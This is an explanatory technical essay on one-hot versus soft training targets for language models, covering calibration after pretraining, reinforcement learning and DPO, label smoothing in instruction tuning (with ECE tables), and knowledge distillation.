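Suppose the phrase "the cat sat on the" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "mat" 50 times, "sofa" 30 times and "floor" 20 times. Each occurrence has a one-hot target, but the average loss over all 100 is the cross-entropy against the soft target (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This average is 1.03 for a model that outputs these probabilities and 2.31 for a model that gives "mat" 0.98 and the other two words 0.01 each. This is the averaging argument for random labels, except that here the training text contains the repeated draws.

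Longer passages rarely recur word for word, but the model can learn from similar ones. "The cat curled up on the" and "The kitten curled up on the" have much the same continuations, and a network that represents the two phrases alike learns about each from the labels of both.

Memorising individual labels is also harder than in image classification, because a language model often makes only about one pass over its text. The loss on each passage is therefore usually computed before the model has trained on that passage, so the training loss is in effect a test loss. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.98 and "sofa" 0.01, and the next word is "sofa", it immediately incurs a loss of 4.6 on that token. The exception is text that appears on many web pages, which a model can memorise.

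For some tokens, the one-hot label is simply the truth. Once a sentence has reached "Barack", the next word is nearly always "Obama".

### Calibration after pretraining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that minimising cross-entropy tends to leave a model calibrated, at least in a weak sense. Suppose the outputs to which a model gives more than some threshold probability receive 70% of its total probability but make up only 60% of real text. If we multiply each of their probabilities by a factor s and rescale everything to add up to 1, the loss near s = 1 changes at a rate of 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 per unit of s, so reducing s slightly below 1 lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of its loss therefore cannot have such a gap if it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

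The argument is about the data the model trains on. It applies equally to an image classifier on its training images, where confidence and accuracy both approach 100%. It is more informative for language models because most of their training text is new to them when they see it.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured whether this calibration extends from single tokens to whole answers. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, which had only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.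 Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Base models lost this calibration and became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step before answering. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training can correct a model's confidence in an answer only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, which answers it is likely to reach. Models usually cannot predict this on hard problems.

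A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many others never appear, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Soft targets would not help here, because each person has only one birthday and the true distribution is therefore one-hot.

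### What reinforcement learning changes

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Kalai and colleagues reprint an early measurement of how this affects calibration, from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

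Rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to always choose the most likely one. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and a right answer earns one point. A model that chooses A with probability p scores 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p on average, which is highest at p = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.6, the probability that A is right. Kalai and colleagues note that most benchmarks similarly give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

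Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to reinforcement learning, trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the language model Mistral 7B. The base version and one fine-tuned on example answers with cross-entropy were better calibrated than the third, which was trained with DPO in addition to this fine-tuning.

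Other measurements after DPO are similar. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ECE of 19.5% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature scaling lowered it only to 11.3%, while further fine-tuning aimed at calibration lowered it to 2.4%. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), another version of the same model had an ECE of 25.2% on medical exam questions, and GPT-4o had 21.2%. Using a pretrained model to adjust the confidence of each cut these errors to 5.4% and 7.0%. For GPT-4o, the pretrained model was the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Pretraining therefore leaves information about uncertainty that can help correct even a different model.

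One-hot labels do not cause this part of the overconfidence, since neither reinforcement learning nor DPO trains on them in the ordinary way.

### One answer per prompt

Instruction tuning, which usually comes before these methods, does use one-hot labels. Developers fine-tune the model on prompts with example answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but the labels no longer behave like repeated draws from a distribution.

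Suppose the data contain the prompt "Suggest a name for a kitten" with the answer "Luna". People would suggest dozens of names, but the dataset has only one, and it may contain no similar prompt with a different answer. If the model gives "Luna" a probability of 0.05, the gradient on its logit is −0.95, so the update raises that probability. Each further epoch raises it again, with no "Milo" or "Simba" examples to lower it. The fixed label on the blurry photograph has the same effect. This is consistent with Berta and colleagues' observation that fine-tuning for several epochs often brings overconfidence back.

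*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) offers another explanation. Test questions usually differ from the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning can make a model's internal features less varied. The paper cites a theoretical bound that links less varied features to worse accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. The two explanations are compatible, and the paper's experiments do not distinguish between them.

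### Label smoothing in instruction tuning

Huang, Lu and Zeng tested whether smoothing the next-token targets prevents the damage. They fine-tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets, once with one-hot targets and once with a smoothing weight of 0.1, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the ECE on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, without smoothing and then with it.

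| Model | Alpaca data | Tulu 3 data | OpenHermes data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.4% → 9.4% | 9.6% → 2.8% | 7.1% → 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3% → 7.3% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 3.8% → 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.3% → 12.5% | 34.1% → 2.0% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

Smoothing also lowered the ECE in every comparison on two other tests, and accuracy never changed by more than about a point. The one-hot format does not determine calibration by itself, as the first column in each pair shows. Llama 3 was trained with one-hot targets both times, but its calibration error was three times as high after Alpaca as after OpenHermes. The main comparison does not include temperature scaling, which did slightly better than smoothing in Müller and colleagues' experiments.

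*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the same problem and remedy carry over to languages missing from the tuning data. The study used two of the instruction datasets and tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has the same roughly 14,000 questions in each of 42 languages. The table shows the average ECE.

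| Model and tuning data | Base model | Tuned, one-hot | Tuned, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Tuning with one-hot targets worsened calibration in all six rows, but by very different amounts. For Mistral it added only one to three points of calibration error, which may be why Nakkiran and colleagues found a fine-tuned Mistral reasonably well calibrated. Smoothing removed most of the increase in error and changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points. In Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data, one-hot tuning raised the model's confidence but not its accuracy.

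The results were weaker on MMLU-ProX, a harder test in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. Smoothing still lowered the average ECE in all six comparisons, but for Llama 3.1 it fell only from 15.9% to 15.3% and from 16.3% to 14.8%. The base Mistral had an ECE of 15.0%, worse than either of its tuned versions, which shows that pretraining does not guarantee good calibration on every task and that instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration.

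### Smoothing over a large vocabulary

Uniform smoothing is a poor fit for a language model's probabilities because nearly every token is impossible in any given place. With 256,000 tokens and a smoothing weight of 0.1, smoothing adds about 0.0000004 to each token's target probability. If 50 tokens could sensibly come next, smoothing gives them a total of about 0.00002, and the other 0.09998 goes to tokens that would make no sense.

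A model that matched this target exactly and sampled freely would write a senseless token about one time in ten. A 100-token answer would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.00003, of containing none. A system that always picks the most probable token avoids these tokens, which is one reason smoothing could help translation while making perplexity worse. Smoothing is a poor choice when developers need the probabilities themselves, such as to sample varied text, judge how likely a passage is, or train another model.

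This drawback doesn't show up on multiple-choice tests, which compare only a few answers. These tests also make the gains from smoothing harder to explain. If a model matches the smoothed target for the answer letter in a four-option question, it gives the right letter a probability of 0.9 and each wrong letter 0.0000004. Rescaled over the four letters, its confidence is above 0.99999, so the target does not directly moderate it. Smoothing must therefore improve calibration on these tests indirectly. Huang and colleagues suggest that it makes the model's features more varied, but the size of the gain has no established explanation.

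Smoothing also helped less in small models. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3 models fine-tuned on the same data, the improvement shrank from the 8B model to the 3B and 1B models. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probabilities enough to become very overconfident. If D is the number of units in the last hidden layer and V the number of tokens, the lowest entropy the model can reach is roughly proportional to

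V × e^(−ρ√D),

where ρ depends on the scale of the weights and activations. More tokens raise this limit, and more hidden units lower it. Gemma 2 2B does not fit the pattern, since it is small, has the largest vocabulary and was by far the most overconfident. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap that Gemma 2 puts on its logits, which is odd, because a cap should make extreme probabilities harder to reach.

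The smoothed loss also prevents some of the usual memory savings because it includes the logits of all the tokens. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2 2B, a standard implementation used about 28 gigabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote one that used about 1.2 gigabytes.

### Full distributions or sampled text

A teacher model can supply better soft targets than uniform smoothing because it puts probability on plausible tokens. In token-level distillation, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position. After "the cat sat on the", the target might give "mat" 0.5, "sofa" 0.3 and "floor" 0.2. Alternatively, the student can train on text the teacher wrote, so each target is a one-hot label for the token the teacher chose. Smaller models have been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 this way, and *A Statistical Perspective on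 Knowledge Distillation* describes them as learning from R1's full written answers, including the reasoning steps.

Developers often have to use one-hot targets. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many companies that sell access to closed models do not provide the logits. Full distributions also take up a lot of space. At two bytes each, 256,000 probabilities take about half a megabyte per token of text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a compromise in which the student learns from only the teacher's K most probable tokens. With K = 1, the loss becomes cross-entropy on the teacher's top token, weighted by its probability. This is closer to using a majority label than a random draw, so the student in the example would always train on "mat" and never learn that "sofa" follows 30% of the time.

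When the teacher samples the training tokens, the one-hot loss equals the soft loss on average but is noisier. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* analyses the effect of this noise in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Students trained on a teacher's probabilities reach the same weights as students trained on labels, but in fewer steps. The difference in gradient noise between the two is at least the variance of the labels, weighted by the size of the inputs.

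For example, suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 for half of the inputs and 0.6 for the other half, and a small student cannot tell the two halves apart. Its best output is 0.7 for both. Its mean squared error is then 0.01 if the targets are the teacher's probabilities, and 0.21 if they are labels sampled from the true probabilities. The difference of 0.20 is the average variance of the labels. In the long run, the student needs about 21 times as many steps with labels to estimate its weight equally well.

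The same paper tested the prediction on a small GPT-2 student with a medium-sized GPT-2 teacher. The student reached a given validation loss in fewer steps when trained on the teacher's distributions than on the actual next tokens. The reduction was largest on text with the least predictable next tokens, where a single token is the noisiest label. The paper also cites a 2025 finding by Busbridge and colleagues that, with enough data, a student with a well-chosen teacher does no better than the same model trained directly on the text. These results suggest that soft next-token targets mainly save training time.

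Comparisons between a teacher's distributions and its sampled text are less one-sided. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila et al., 2026) compares students trained on teacher-written text using the teacher's sampled tokens, its full distributions or a mixture of the two losses. The table shows their average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming.

| Teacher and student | Sampled tokens | Full distributions | Best mixture |
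|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to 1B, reasoning | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B to 3B, reasoning | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B to 1.5B, mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B to 1.3B, programming | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |

Training on full distributions beat training on sampled tokens in three of the four rows, but the margin was wide only for the small Llama student. Mixing the two beat using either alone in every row. These mixtures use a modified one-hot loss, but simply adding the two losses with a fixed weight also beat either loss alone in both reasoning comparisons.

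The mixture helped when the student wrote its own text, although on text written by the teacher, the student's probabilities were further from the teacher's than when it trained on full distributions alone. When a student writing its own text picks an unlikely token, it must continue from a passage unlike any in its training data, and its errors can build up. This problem is called exposure bias.

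Wang and colleagues distinguish positions where the next token must be exact from positions where several tokens would do. Replacing a plus sign with a minus sign ruins a calculation, while replacing "excellent" with "great" changes little. They argue that one-hot targets reduce the risk of a wrong token where the token must be exact, and that full distributions preserve variety where several would do. Consistent with this, giving the one-hot loss more weight where the teacher was confident generally worked better than a fixed mixture of the two losses, and reversing the rule hurt performance.

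Students trained on sampled tokens produced more concentrated outputs, even though such tokens have the same average as the teacher's distribution and so should not make a student more certain than its teacher. This is probably because a finite set of sampled text gives each passage a single fixed continuation, as in instruction tuning. Overconfidence makes one-hot labels a poor source of probabilities, but it may help when the student has to write a long answer without a wrong step. Training on the student's own text addresses exposure bias more directly, but it is much slower. In the comparison with Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, the fixed mixture scored about 1.4% higher on average and took about a tenth as long per training step.
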